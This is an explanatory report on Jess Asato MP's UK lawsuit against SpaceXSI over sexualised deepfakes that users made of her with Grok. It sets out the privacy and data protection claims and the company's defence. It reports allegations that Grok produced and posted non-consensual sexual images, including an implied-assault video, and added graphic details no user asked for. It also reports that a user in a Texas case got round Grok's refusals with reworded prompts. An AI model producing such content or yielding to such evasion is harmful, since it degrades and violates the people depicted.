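# Jess Asato's lawsuit over sexualised Grok images, and SpaceXSI's denial of liability

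## The images, the lawsuit and the two legal claims

Jess Asato, a Labour member of the UK Parliament, is suing the company now called SpaceXSI, which makes the AI chatbot Grok, in the High Court in London. In January 2026, users of the social media platform X used Grok to make fake sexualised pictures and video of her. She alleges two civil wrongs, misuse of private information and breach of data protection law, and argues that the company is liable because of how it designed and trained the chatbot. SpaceXSI denies liability, and no court has ruled on the claim.

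*Who answers for AI* (2026), by the law firm Slaughter and May, described the case as believed to be the first English claim over non-consensual intimate deepfakes (realistic fake images or video of real people). It added that nobody had yet tested either area of law on the output of generative AI.

### Asato, Grok and the January images

Asato is the MP for Lowestoft, on the Suffolk coast. She spent about 18 months campaigning for a ban on nudification apps, which use AI to make people in photographs appear naked, according to Tech Times UK's *MP Who Campaigned Against AI Porn Says Grok Generated Sexualised Images* (2026). She has also argued that general-purpose chatbots can do similar harm and should come under the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to tackle illegal material.

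Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grok in 2023 and distributes it through X. In December 2025, it added an image feature that let users tag Grok in a post, point it at someone's photograph and say what to change. Computer Weekly's *Lucie Audibert, solicitor in MP Jess Asato's Grok case* (2026) gives "hey @grok put her in a bikini" as the typical wording. The feature required neither editing skill nor the consent of the person in the photograph. Asato says Grok then posted the results from an account that the company controls. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days.

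On 6 January, during that wave, Asato posted on X that using AI to strip women without consent was sexual assault. Users began asking Grok for similar images of her around 11 January, according to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk's xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026). The next day she posted that she had not consented and that this was digital sexual abuse. She also told Parliament that month that she had been "stripped into a bikini by AI on X" but that many victims had suffered far more, according to The Standard's *UK MP sues Musk's xAI over fake sexualised images*.

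The material varies, and this affects the legal argument. Some pictures put Asato in a bikini and exaggerated her breasts. Others added a swastika or a hammer and sickle, or showed her in a kitchen, pregnant with quintuplets. She was most disturbed by a video that users had Grok make from a television interview she gave. It shows a group of men surrounding her, chloroforming her and lifting her skirt. The video implies a sexual assault but contains no nudity. Asato has said that much of the content did not nudify her, and that her complaint is the lack of consent.

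xAI was changing Grok's settings during the same fortnight. Her lawyers allege that from around 9 January it put a "spicy mode" behind a paid subscription. In mid-January, according to Claims Journal's *British Lawmaker Sues Musk's xAI Over Sexualized Grok Images* (2026), which carried a Reuters report, the company said it had restricted image editing and blocked pictures of people in revealing clothing in places where they are illegal. If these dates are right, the first requests about Asato came after the paywall and before the wider restrictions. Reuters found in early February that Grok would still produce sexualised images of people, even when the user warned that the subject did not consent.

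### What X did with her reports

Asato says that she and others reported the content to X, and that X repeatedly rejected their complaints. She says the material came down only after a lawyer contacted the platform, Tech Times UK reported.

According to Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026), the company says in its defence that it removed the images that broke its terms, including the chloroform video, and left others up. The dispute over how an obviously artificial picture can affect someone's privacy is mainly about the images it left up.

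Other people seem to have had similar trouble. In June, AWO, the law firm acting for Asato, set up a takedown service for people whose images had been manipulated online. Lucie Audibert, a solicitor there, told Computer Weekly that X had removed much of what they reported slowly or not at all, and that lawyers' letters worked better, though it often took several rounds. Audibert represents claimants and hears from people whose reports have failed, so her account is a poor guide to how often X's reporting system works.

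### The defendant and its names

Press coverage has used three names for Grok's maker. It was xAI when users made the images and when Asato sued, and JURIST gives the defendant's formal name at that point as X.AI LLC. It was renamed SpaceXAI after it became part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX. On 4 October 2026 Musk announced that the AI business would be SpaceXSI, with "SI" for super intelligence. *Why SpaceXAI Is Rebranding As SpaceXSI* (Frank, 2026) linked the change to President Trump's push to replace the term "artificial intelligence", which he had told the United Nations sounded fake. The defence therefore came from SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC, but the new name does not affect the claim.

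SpaceX also owns X, according to Computer Weekly's *Labour MP Jess Asato launches legal action over Grok deepfakes* (2026), but separate legal entities run the platform and the chatbot. The Information Commissioner's Office, or ICO (2026), which regulates data protection in the UK, treated them separately on 3 February when it opened formal investigations into both X Internet Unlimited Company and X.AI LLC. Asato's claim is against the chatbot company, but her reports went to the platform, so the defendant is not necessarily responsible for how X handled them. However, SpaceXSI's lawyers describe the removals as something SpaceXSI did, which blurs the distinction in practice.

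### From the claim to the defence

Asato filed her claim on 3 June 2026. According to Claims Journal, she wanted damages, a declaration that the company had broken the law, and an order to prevent further breaches. AWO's legal director, Ravi Naik, speaks for her alongside Audibert, and Slaughter and May understood that she had also instructed a senior barrister, Marie Demetriou KC. According to ABC News' *UK lawmaker says she is suing Elon Musk's company* (2026), Asato said she hoped to set a precedent that companies can be liable for the design of their AI systems, and hoped that others would join her. Keir Starmer, prime minister at the time, said he supported the action "100%".

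Her side gave the first detailed account of her case on 28 July, when it made public the particulars of claim, the document that sets out the facts and legal grounds on which a claimant relies. In it, she requests an order that xAI delete every copy of the images and "implement effective and permanent technical measures" so that Grok cannot generate images of her or train on her data. This request seems to be part of her June claim, although some of that week's coverage reads as though she had made a new, urgent application to the court. She was already seeking an order against further illegality in June, and GDN Online, which carried the Reuters report of 28 July, took the more specific wording from the court filings. The Next Web's *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* also described the request as building on the June claim. At that point xAI had filed no defence and the court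 had set no hearing date.

SpaceXSI's defence is dated 29 October, and Claims Journal published the Reuters report on it on 20 November. The company argues that reasonable viewers would take the remaining images for AI-made fiction, that it did not determine what users typed, and that Asato is not entitled to the order. She responded in a press statement that SpaceXSI "wants to have it both ways". By early December 2026, no formal reply from her, hearing date or ruling had become public.

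### How far the case has got

An English civil claim starts with a short claim form, which names the parties and states the nature of the claim and the remedy sought. The particulars of claim can come with it or, as seems to have happened here, some weeks later. The defendant then files a defence, which must admit each allegation, deny it with reasons, or decline to admit it, leaving the claimant to prove it. The claimant may file a reply.

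After that a judge sets a timetable. The two sides disclose relevant documents to each other, including ones that hurt their own case, and exchange witness statements. A trial follows unless the parties settle or one persuades the court to end the case early because the other has no real prospect of winning. Asato's claim is in the Media and Communications List, the part of the High Court's King's Bench Division that handles privacy and data protection disputes. A judge normally hears these cases without a jury. Asato has to show that her version of the disputed facts is more likely than not to be true. Whoever loses can seek permission to appeal.

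The case has reached the defence stage, so nearly everything public about it comes from pleadings, the formal documents in which each side states its position, or from what the parties have told journalists. A party must confirm that it believes its own pleading, but no judge has assessed the claims and no witness has been questioned on them. Asato's account of Grok's internal instructions and SpaceXSI's account of how reasonable people would see the pictures are therefore both untested.

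Once a defendant admits a fact, the claimant need not prove it. In her November statement, Asato says the company admits that it built the model, rewrote users' requests to add graphic details of its own, pulled images from across the internet and published the results. If the defence does concede all of that, much of the trial will be about the law rather than what happened. But this is her summary of her opponent's document, and the passages Reuters quotes from the defence are on other points.

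Disclosure could matter more here than in most privacy cases. Audibert told Computer Weekly that her team has very limited information about how Grok works, because AI companies publish so little. A claim about design choices depends on evidence of what the designers chose and what they knew at the time, most of which is probably in SpaceXSI's files.

### Why these two claims

Both claims rest on law that is older than Grok. Britain's newer, more specific rules give Asato little direct help. The Online Safety Act lets the regulator Ofcom fine platforms, but Audibert points out that it gives victims no right to sue. The offence of creating a non-consensual intimate image of an adult took effect in February 2026, some weeks after users had Grok make the first pictures of Asato. Slaughter and May gave 29 June 2026 as the start date for a further offence, which covers companies that make or supply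 a generator of such images. Asato's particulars cite the criminal law, including the February offence, but her right to sue has to come from other law.

The two claims are separate, and one can succeed if the other fails. Misuse of private information is a tort, a civil wrong that judges developed case by case, while the data protection claim comes from legislation. The Associated Press report that ABC News carried in June wrongly combined them as misuse of private information "under the Data Protection Act".

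### Misuse of private information

A court decides this claim in two stages. It first asks whether the claimant had a reasonable expectation of privacy in the information, that is, whether a reasonable person in her position would expect it to be private. This depends on circumstances such as what the information is, how the defendant obtained it, whether the claimant consented and how its use affected her. An MP can have such an expectation, though her public role affects how far it extends. The claim fails at this stage if the claimant had no reasonable expectation of privacy.

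If she did, the court weighs her right to privacy under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights against any competing right, usually freedom of expression under Article 10. Neither right has automatic priority. The barristers' chambers 3PB considered this balance during the January episode, in *Grok around and find out. Or not* (2026), and thought it "hardly a close call" where someone makes a sexually explicit deepfake without consent. That view may carry over to the chloroform video, but it is harder to apply to a picture of an MP with a hammer and sickle, which a defendant could present as crude political mockery.

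Computer Weekly likens the tort to negligence, but the comparison is loose. The court considers the information and what the defendant did with it, and does not test for carelessness.

Most claims of this kind involve something true that the claimant wanted to keep private, such as a medical record or an affair. The images of Asato reveal no such fact, because users had Grok make them up. Audibert expects the argument to centre on whether a deepfake counts as an image of the victim, in which she has an expectation of privacy. Asato's side says it does when the image looks exactly like the person and its purpose is to degrade her. SpaceXSI uses its point about obvious fiction to contest this first stage.

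### Data protection

The second claim relies on the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, and the Data Protection Act 2018, which applies alongside it. Both govern the processing of personal data, meaning information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. Processing covers almost anything one can do with data, including collecting, altering, publishing and deleting it. The information need not be secret or embarrassing, so a claimant on this ground does not have to show that she expected privacy. A photograph on a politician's public profile qualifies as personal data if people can tell who she is.

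Asato has to sue the right party. The main duties fall on the controller, which is whoever determines, alone or with others, the purposes and means of the processing (roughly, why and how the data is used). A business that only handles data on a controller's instructions is a processor and has fewer duties. Asato claims in her particulars that xAI is a controller both for the way it designed, trained and instructed Grok and for the images it published. When SpaceXSI says it "did not determine" the content of users' prompts, it is using the verb from the legal definition.

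JURIST lists five articles of the UK GDPR that Asato says the company breached:

- Article 5 sets the general principles, among them that a controller must treat people's data lawfully, fairly and transparently.
- Article 6 requires a lawful basis for each use of the data, such as consent or a legitimate interest that the person's own rights do not outweigh.
- Article 9 gives extra protection to sensitive categories, which include health, political opinions and sex life.
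- Article 21 gives people a right to object to some kinds of processing.
- Article 25 requires controllers to build data protection into the design of a system and into its default settings.

Article 25 is the closest match to her central complaint, since it makes design a legal duty in its own right.

If a data protection claim succeeds, the court can award compensation under Article 82 for distress as well as financial loss. It can also make a compliance order under section 167 of the 2018 Act, requiring a controller to take, or stop taking, specified steps to comply with the law. The court would use such an order to require the deletion of the images and the permanent technical measures that Asato wants.

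## Asato's case: the company designed Grok to do this

Both of Asato's claims rest on the allegation that xAI built and ran Grok in a way that let users make sexualised images without tricking the chatbot. She alleges that xAI trained a model that could sexualise a real woman's photograph, gave it standing instructions that discouraged refusals, weakened filters that might have caught the requests, and posted the results on X from Grok's own account. Her lawyer Ravi Naik called the outcome "a choice, not a glitch", Computer Weekly reported in June.

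Her lawyers set out this argument in the particulars of claim (claim number KB-2026-002373), which JURIST has covered in the most detail. Howse (2026), in *xAI liable for enabling Grok's deepfake sexualized images, UK lawsuit argues*, reduced it to the claim that xAI should be liable because the design of the underlying model enabled it to generate such images. This summary makes the case sound weaker than it is, because Asato's better points concern what xAI did beyond building a capable model. Almost any good image generator can produce an image of a particular woman in a bikini, and it would be a stretch to hold every developer liable for that capability alone.

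### The instructions xAI gave Grok

Asato's main evidence is Grok's system prompt, the company's standing instructions, which the model receives with every user's prompt. Her lawyers say xAI told Grok that it had "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content" and should "assume good intent". They allege that these instructions led Grok to comply with requests that other chatbots would refuse. If they can prove that other chatbots would refuse those requests, it would show that xAI could have made Grok refuse them too, but chose not to.

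GDN Online gives two more lines that her lawyers cite. In one, xAI told Grok to "not provide assistance to users who are clearly trying to engage in criminal activity". This helps the company because it shows that xAI set a limit, but the limit was weak in January, when it was already an offence to share an intimate deepfake of an adult but not to create one. A model instructed to assume good intent would also seldom conclude that a user was "clearly" attempting a crime.

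The other line lifts all restrictions on "fictional adult sexual content with dark or violent themes". SpaceXSI can reply that a serving MP is not a fictional character, but in its own defence it calls the pictures it left up "fictitious". If a doctored picture of a real woman counts as fiction, this permission would seem to cover sexual pictures of her.

The "good intent" instruction may help Asato less than it seems to. Ars Technica reported it months before she sued, in *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have "good intent"*, and the concern then was about children. Lieff Cabraser (2026), an American law firm suing xAI on behalf of three victims of AI-generated child abuse images, alleges that xAI told Grok to assume good intent when a user wrote "teenage" or "girl". In that context, the instruction seems to be about whether those words mean the person is a child. Asato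 is an adult, so it may not have affected the requests about her.

It is also unclear which instructions Grok had when users made the images. Copies of its prompts online differ. The flat "no restrictions" line appears in the version for outside developers, while the consumer apps seem to have had longer and more qualified guidance. xAI has published some of its prompts, but not all. In 2025, xAI quoted a line from Grok's prompt to explain why it had begun posting antisemitic remarks, and the software developer Simon Willison noticed that the line was missing from the published prompt history. Asato needs the exact text that applied on X from about 11 January, and probably only SpaceXSI can supply it.

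### Filters, warnings and "spicy mode"

Asato's lawyers also allege that xAI weakened earlier safety filters. Press accounts of the claim do not say which filters or when, but other reports give the allegation some support. According to a CNN report cited by Computer Weekly, Musk asked staff in 2025 to loosen Grok's restrictions because he was unhappy about "over-censoring", and three members of the safety team left soon afterwards. A former xAI engineer, Devin Kim, says in a wrongful termination lawsuit that he repeatedly complained that the company neglected safety. He left in September 2025, three months before xAI launched the image feature that users used against Asato. Neither his account nor hers has been tested.

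The Consumer Federation of America (2025) gave a more specific public warning in August 2025. Its request for an investigation into Grok's image tool quoted a reviewer who got topless videos of Taylor Swift on the first try, without asking for nudity. After that, xAI could hardly argue that the risk to real women was unforeseeable. Asato does not have to prove foreseeability as a separate element of either claim. However, Article 25 of the UK GDPR requires a controller to take account of the risks to people when it designs a system, and it is hard to justify leaving out a risk that was already public.

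xAI allegedly put "spicy mode", Grok's setting for sexual content, behind a paywall three days after Asato's post about sexual assault and about two days before users began asking for images of her. The company could present the paywall as a safeguard, since it reduced the number of people with access. For Asato, it is evidence that xAI knew by then how people were using Grok and charged for the feature instead of switching it off. If the people who targeted her needed a subscription to do so, the company also made money from them, but the public accounts do not establish that they needed one.

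SpaceXSI describes the same period very differently. In a statement of 23 November, the company said that people who tried to make explicit images of real people were "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards" (quoted in Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*). It was responding to lawsuits by Oregon and Virginia, not to Asato, but the factual dispute is much the same. In her case, it should be possible to settle that dispute by looking at the requests. If users only tagged Grok and described what they wanted, they were not circumventing safeguards.

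### Details that nobody requested

Besides claiming that xAI failed to stop its users, Asato's lawyers allege that Grok sometimes added sexual or explicit details unprompted. The main example is the chloroform video. According to JURIST, Asato says no user asked for some of what it shows, including the men pulling up her clothing.

SpaceXSI argues that it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts". Even if that is true, it does not explain the lifted skirt, which Asato says was not in any prompt. If she is right, that detail came from the company's model or from a step in which its software rewrote the request. It would then be hard to treat the company as merely carrying out the user's idea, which matters to whether it was a controller and whether it misused her information. This may also affect the size of any damages awarded, because she is seeking aggravated damages,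 which compensate a claimant for extra distress caused by the defendant's behaviour.

Image models always add things users did not ask for. Someone who types "put her in a bikini" has not specified a colour, a pose or the light, so the model has to supply them. SpaceXSI can say that the skirt was another such detail, added to complete a scene whose violence came from the user. The allegation will therefore be strongest where the addition changed the nature of the picture, for example from mocking to sexual. To prove that, her lawyers need to compare each request with its result. Where a user tagged Grok in a public post, the wording may survive on X or in a screenshot. For images made in private, they would need the company's logs.

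McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues (2026), in a report on chatbots and violence against women and girls, distinguish abuse that a chatbot initiates from abuse that it helps a user commit. The video falls between the two if a user asked for an assault and Grok made it more sexual. Swansea University, summarising the report, says that design choices encourage such abuse and that the harms are "not simply the result of user misuse". Asato argues something similar, and Clare McGlynn has signed a public statement supporting her lawsuit, so a court would probably not treat the report as independent evidence on this point.

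### How the facts fit the data protection articles

The public accounts of the particulars list the alleged facts and the five articles of the UK GDPR separately, and don't show which fact is alleged to breach which article. The pairings here are inferences from what each article requires. They all depend on the company having been a controller, which it disputes by pointing to its users' prompts.

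**Article 25** covers most of the design allegations. It requires a controller to put appropriate safeguards in place both when it decides how to process data and while it is processing it. Whether safeguards are appropriate depends on the state of the art, their cost and the risks to people. The permissive system prompt, the weakened filters and the lack of any check for consent would all be relevant, as would evidence that other chatbots refused the same requests. xAI also tightened its own restrictions within weeks, which suggests that better protection was affordable, though it is not an admission that the earlier product was unlawful. Article 25 also requires that, by default, personal data not be made available to an indefinite number of people without the individual's intervention. This seems to fit Asato's case well, because Grok posted its results in public, but it is not clear whether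 her lawyers rely on it.

AWO says the case will test whether xAI's processing was lawful, fair and transparent, as Article 5 requires. Turning a woman's photograph into a sexual image to humiliate her is hard to describe as fair. The article also requires personal data to be accurate. A video of an assault that never happened is inaccurate, although SpaceXSI would presumably answer that nobody took it for a record of real events.

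Under Article 6, the company needs a lawful basis for the processing. Asato did not consent, so it would most likely have to rely on its legitimate interests and show that the processing was necessary for them. This may be easier for training than for output, since there is at least a respectable argument for training a general model on public photographs of politicians. It is much harder to see what legitimate interest requires a chatbot to generate an image of one of them in a bikini. Outsiders can check very little about the training. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* gave xAI a score of zero for disclosing which data from its own products and services it used to build its model.

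**Article 9** bars the use of sensitive data unless an exception applies. Three of its categories clearly match the images: health (the pregnancy), sex life (the sexualised pictures) and political opinions (the swastika and the hammer and sickle). But the images are fake, so a picture of Asato with a swastika reveals nothing about her politics. Article 9 looks like the least secure of the five, because a court might well decide that it protects only real information about a person.

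Under Article 21, if someone objects to processing that rests on legitimate interests, the controller has to stop unless it can show compelling grounds to continue. Asato posted on 12 January that she had not consented, and she reported the content to X. SpaceXSI could argue that neither was an objection addressed to the company that runs Grok. The lawyers' letters that followed may be better evidence of an objection, depending on who received them and when.

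### Can a company be liable for a design?

Naik's central principle is that AI developers should be accountable for their design choices, Computer Weekly reported. Members of other professions already are, to some extent. An architect who leaves the railing off a balcony can be liable when someone falls, even if that person chose to stand there. On Asato's account, Grok's missing safeguards were a similar design failure.

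The comparison has two problems. First, an architect is usually liable for negligence or for breaking a contract with the client, and Asato alleges neither. English law has no general rule that a company must compensate people for distress caused by a badly designed product, so her lawyers have to fit the argument into privacy and data protection law. Second, the comparison is weaker when a third person acts deliberately. If a tenant pushes a guest off a sound balcony, the guest would sue the tenant, not the architect, and SpaceXSI would say that its users are likewise responsible for the images.

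The comparison also understates her case, because an architect's work ends when the building is finished, but xAI went on running Grok. According to Asato, the company's own system processed each request, produced each picture and published it from an account the company controls. If the court accepts this, she has less need for a new rule about design, because she can point to what the company itself did with her image.

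The privacy claim depends on this argument more than the data protection claim does. Audibert's argument relies partly on the purpose of the images, which was to degrade Asato. But that was the users' purpose, and nothing public suggests that anyone at xAI had her in mind. Her lawyers therefore have to persuade the court either that the company's purpose does not matter once it has published the image, or that a company that removes the safeguards and posts the results shares responsibility for what its users intended.

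### "Both ways"

Asato responded to the defence on 19 November in a statement that Claims Journal quoted. She said that SpaceXSI "wants to have it both ways" because it admits doing everything that produced the images but "claims it is a neutral bystander". The phrase "neutral bystander" is Asato's and does not appear in the passages of the defence that Reuters quoted.

The four admissions she lists are not equally easy to check:

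| What Asato says the company admits | What can be checked |
|---|---|
| It built the model | Not in doubt. xAI launched Grok under its own name in 2023. |
| It rewrote users' requests and added graphic details | Not confirmed by the published extracts from the defence. Admitting that software rewords requests is much less damaging than admitting that it made them more graphic. |
| It pulled images from across the internet | Unclear. This could mean collecting training data or finding pictures of Asato in response to a request. |
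| It published the results from an account it controls | Anyone could see Grok's posts on X. Which company legally controls the account is a separate matter, since X is a different entity. |

The second admission matters most because, if the defence does concede that the company added graphic details, Asato has already won one of the most important factual arguments in the case. The admission is compatible with the sentence Reuters did quote, since a company can leave the user's prompt alone and still change the version that reaches the image model.

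Her charge of inconsistency is legally weaker, because defendants may properly admit what they did and deny that it was unlawful, and often do. She has a better point about control. SpaceXSI says it took down the images that broke its terms and left others up, so it did decide what happened to pictures of her after users had asked for them. But it made those decisions after Grok had produced the pictures, and they do not prove that it controlled how Grok made them. It is also unclear how much stayed online. Computer Weekly reported in June that AWO had secured the removal of the offending images, while the defence, dated October, refers to some that the company left up.

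### Who else might sue

When she filed the claim, Asato asked anyone in the UK whose image Grok had misused to come forward and support it. Slaughter and May saw indications in June that similar claims were "waiting in the wings". Audibert has said that AWO's takedown service received a substantial number of enquiries after it opened that month. There is no public figure for how many of those people intend to sue, and someone who wants a picture removed may not want to go to court. At the time of the interview with Audibert, Computer Weekly reported that no victim of Grok's deepfakes had received redress.

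More than 100 campaigners and organisations have backed the claim, including Refuge, Rape Crisis England & Wales and the Fawcett Society. In Stop AI Abuse's *Statement on Legal Action*, they hope the case will be a first step towards accountability and "open a path to redress" for other victims. The End Violence Against Women Coalition (2026), which helped organise the statement, says the case aims to establish that technology companies can be responsible for the design and "foreseeable harms" of their systems. Slaughter and May thinks a ruling against the company could lead courts to extend developers' liability to other wrongs, citing American defamation claims over AI-generated statements as an example.

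A win would probably do less than that at first. A High Court judgment binds the lower courts, and other High Court judges usually follow it, but it would not entitle anyone else to compensation. Each claimant would still have to prove what images Grok made of her and how they harmed her. She could rely on the court's reading of the law, and perhaps on documents made public at the trial. If Asato and SpaceXSI settle, there will be no precedent.

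## SpaceXSI's case: plainly fictional images, made at users' request

In response to Asato's privacy claim, SpaceXSI argues that the pictures of her still online are too obviously fictional to invade her privacy. In response to her data protection claim, it argues that users, not the company, decided what to ask Grok for. The defence is public only through press coverage, chiefly the Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, which quotes two short passages, so some of the reasoning below is reconstructed.

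### The images it removed and the images it kept

SpaceXSI's lawyers say the company removed the images that broke its terms, including the chloroform video. They defend the others by arguing that "reasonable and sensible persons" would understand them to be "AI-generated, fictitious and implausible" and not realistic. They say Asato therefore had no reasonable expectation of privacy. If the court agrees, her misuse claim over those pictures fails at the first stage, and the judge doesn't have to weigh her privacy against freedom of expression.

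In the quoted passage, the lawyers do not explain how what viewers think affects the privacy Asato could expect. Their most likely reasoning is that a viewer who knows a picture is made up learns nothing about her from it, and that a picture which reveals nothing about her contains no private information. The first step is a factual claim that can be tested against evidence. The second is a legal claim and is more open to challenge, because the usual test concerns a reasonable person in the claimant's position, not viewers.

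"Implausible" is the most important of the company's three adjectives, because every deepfake is AI-generated and fictitious, even a flawless fake nude that would fool the subject's family. The company's argument is stronger for pictures that nobody could take for a real event, such as an MP in a kitchen, pregnant with quintuplets, than for a picture of Asato in a bikini, which is plausible. SpaceXSI could reply that Grok posted the pictures from its own account, so anyone who saw the original post knew where they came from, but that does not cover copies that people saw elsewhere.

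Reuters links this argument only to the images left online, so it is unclear whether the company also applies it to the chloroform video. If obvious fiction cannot breach privacy, the argument should cover the video too, because few people would believe that men had drugged an MP during a television interview. But the video uses real footage of her, and the company may have a separate answer for it. SpaceXSI did not admit the video was unlawful by removing it, since a company's rules can be stricter than the law. Still, it could lose on the video even if it wins on every image it left up.

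### Who decided what to ask for

On data protection, Reuters quotes SpaceXSI as arguing that it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts". The reasoning is probably that a user chose Asato as the target, directed Grok to a photograph of her and described the image they wanted, while the company had no aim concerning her and offered the same feature to everyone. On this view, the user was the controller for each image and the company was at most a processor.

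This argument covers only part of her claim, which is also about how the company built Grok. Users' prompts had no role in Grok's design or original training. SpaceXSI presumably has other answers on those points. Reuters introduces the quoted words with "including because", which suggests that the defence contains reasons the report leaves out.

*A UK MP’s lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers for what Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026) presented the case as a dispute over whether the user or the company made the images. That describes the data protection argument well, but the strength of the fiction argument does not depend on who made them.

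### Why one argument can succeed without the other

If the judge accepts that the remaining pictures are obvious fiction, the misuse claim over them fails, but the data protection claim survives because it does not depend on the information being private. The photographs that users gave Grok to alter were also real.

If the judge rejects the fiction argument but accepts that users alone determined what happened to Asato's data, Asato would lose the data protection claim over the images. Her misuse claim would continue, because it does not depend on who the controller was. She would still have to show that the company itself misused her information, and her best evidence would be that Grok published the images. SpaceXSI might blame its users in response to this claim too, but Reuters reports that argument only in connection with data protection.

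To avoid all liability, the company has to defeat both claims, and it may need more than these two arguments to do so. If Asato wins only one claim, the remedies open to her depend on which one it is. For example, the court can make a compliance order only for a breach of data protection law.

SpaceXSI also says that she is not entitled to the order she seeks. Reuters does not report its reasons. The company may mean only that there is nothing to remedy, because it did nothing unlawful. It may also be arguing that the judge should decline to make an order even after finding a breach, as judges can. One possible ground is that xAI has already fixed the problem. According to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026), the company said its January restrictions on the Grok account covered everyone on X, including paying subscribers. That argument would be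 hard to rely on without newer evidence, because Grok still complied in Reuters' February tests.

### Reasons the company could add

Four further arguments would support SpaceXSI's position. None appears in the published extracts from the defence, though the full defence may include some of them.

The first argument is that privacy law protects facts, not inventions. Someone who leaks a medical record takes away the patient's control over true information. English law deals with damaging falsehoods mainly through defamation, which protects reputation, and a picture that nobody believes does little harm to a reputation. On this argument, Asato would be using privacy law to punish insults that are not defamatory. The argument goes well beyond the passage Reuters quotes, because it would also excuse a realistic fake nude. English judges have sometimes protected false information about a person's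 private life, so SpaceXSI has good reason to rely on the narrower point that the images are obviously fictional.

The second argument is about satire. *The Grok Nudify Controversy Is Another Example of the Need for International* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that Elon Musk called efforts to stop non-consensual sexual images an "excuse for censorship". The serious case behind that slogan is that Article 10 gives political expression strong protection, even when it is offensive. Cartoonists have long drawn politicians in humiliating scenes without their consent, and requiring consent would let politicians veto mockery of themselves. Grok also makes visual ridicule, once limited to professionals, available to people who cannot draw.

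A defender could add that users made the images after Asato entered the debate herself by publicly condemning AI undressing, and that the swastika and the hammer and sickle are comments on her politics, however crude. Judges are also badly placed to decide which jokes about an MP are political enough to deserve protection.

This argument is strongest for the pictures with political symbols. It is much weaker for a bikini picture whose only apparent purpose is to sexualise Asato, and weaker still for a simulated assault. Asato has rights of expression too, and sexual images made in response to a woman's political statement may discourage her and others from speaking. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the company's account of its own role. If SpaceXSI claims the images as its own expression, it will find it harder to say that users were responsible for them. If it is defending its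 users' expression, it has to explain why a company that did not choose the message should benefit from the protection.

Data protection law has its own exemption for journalism, art and literature, but it applies only if the controller reasonably believes that publication is in the public interest. A company that posts images automatically would struggle to show that it held this belief about a particular picture of Asato.

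Another argument is that the maker of a general-purpose tool should not be liable for every use of it. People can use the same feature to change a background or put themselves in a costume. If xAI were liable whenever someone misused it, the safest course would be to block all pictures of public figures, including harmless ones. xAI's acceptable use policy fits this view of Grok as a tool, telling users that the company aimed to "maximize your control over how you use our Service" (xAI, 2025). Salvaggio (2026), in *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Disaster*, objected that Grok, unlike Photoshop, published what people made with it directly on a social network. The comparison with ordinary software therefore works better for images that users made privately than for those Grok posted on X.

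Finally, SpaceXSI could argue that users who create or share intimate deepfakes are the right people to punish, and that the criminal law already does so. Asato could also sue the users who targeted her, if she can identify them. But the newer offence of supplying a tool for generating such images makes it hard to argue that Parliament wanted only users to be responsible.

### The lawsuit against Terry Harwood

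On 14 July 2026, while Asato's claim was pending, xAI sued a Grok user, Terry Wayne Harwood, in federal court in Texas. It alleged that Harwood, a 67-year-old man from South Carolina, had used Grok to make child sexual abuse material and explicit images of other people without their consent. Brittain (2026), in *Musk’s xAI sues Grok user over sexualized ‘deepfakes’*, reported that police had arrested Harwood earlier that year on charges of sexually exploiting minors. He had not publicly responded to the lawsuit when the press reported it.

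xAI calls Grok "a neutral tool, subject to user control" in the complaint, according to Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok*. The document opens with a screenshot of a January post by Musk, who warned that people using Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". The user is therefore in the position of someone uploading a picture, and Grok's part in making it drops out of view. SpaceXSI's point about prompts in London rests on a similar idea.

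xAI's factual allegations against Harwood are more specific than anything known of the London defence. xAI says that he opened several accounts under false identities and wrote misleading prompts to get round Grok's safeguards. According to The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible for what*, the company also says that Grok refused his requests and that he kept submitting altered versions. *xAI Sues Grok User For Generating Nonconsensual Sexualized Deepfakes* (Moon, 2026) dates the alleged conduct to between December 2025 and February 2026, which includes the weeks when users were making images of Asato.

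If xAI can prove this, it has a good argument that Harwood bears most of the blame. The argument would be harder to apply to Asato's case, because there is no public evidence that Grok refused the requests about her or that anyone had to disguise them. The refusals also make it harder to describe Grok as a neutral tool, because xAI decides which requests Grok refuses and so partly controls it.

xAI wants damages, a permanent ban on Harwood using its service and an order that he cover its costs if his alleged victims sue the company. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* quotes the complaint at length, including xAI's figures for its enforcement in 2026: 52,222 suspended accounts, 73,604 reports to the American clearing house for child abuse material, and at least 244 resulting arrests. These support the company's claim that it acts against users who break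 its rules. They say little about adult victims like Asato, whose images would not go to that clearing house.

Techdirt's writer has long argued that users, not platforms, should be liable for what users do. But he objected that Musk himself had promoted the bikini trend by having Grok put Musk's head on a picture of a man in a bikini and replying "perfect" to the result.

One part of the Texas complaint may be awkward for the company's defence in London. xAI alleges there that Harwood, by making explicit images of people without their consent, broke a term against using Grok to violate "a person's privacy or their right to publicity". The company thus treated fake images as a breach of privacy when it was suing the person who made them. That is compatible with its defence against Asato if the Harwood images were realistic and explicit and the remaining pictures of Asato are neither. But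 the company could not consistently argue that an invented image can never breach anyone's privacy.

### What users agree to

The company's contracts with its users also make users responsible for the images. xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026), effective from April, define "User Content" as including both what a user gives Grok and what Grok produces, and require the user to "accept liability" for all of it. An earlier version already made users responsible for both. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), last updated on 27 October, add the statement "We are not responsible for User Content". The update came two days before the date on the defence, but no public evidence connects the two.

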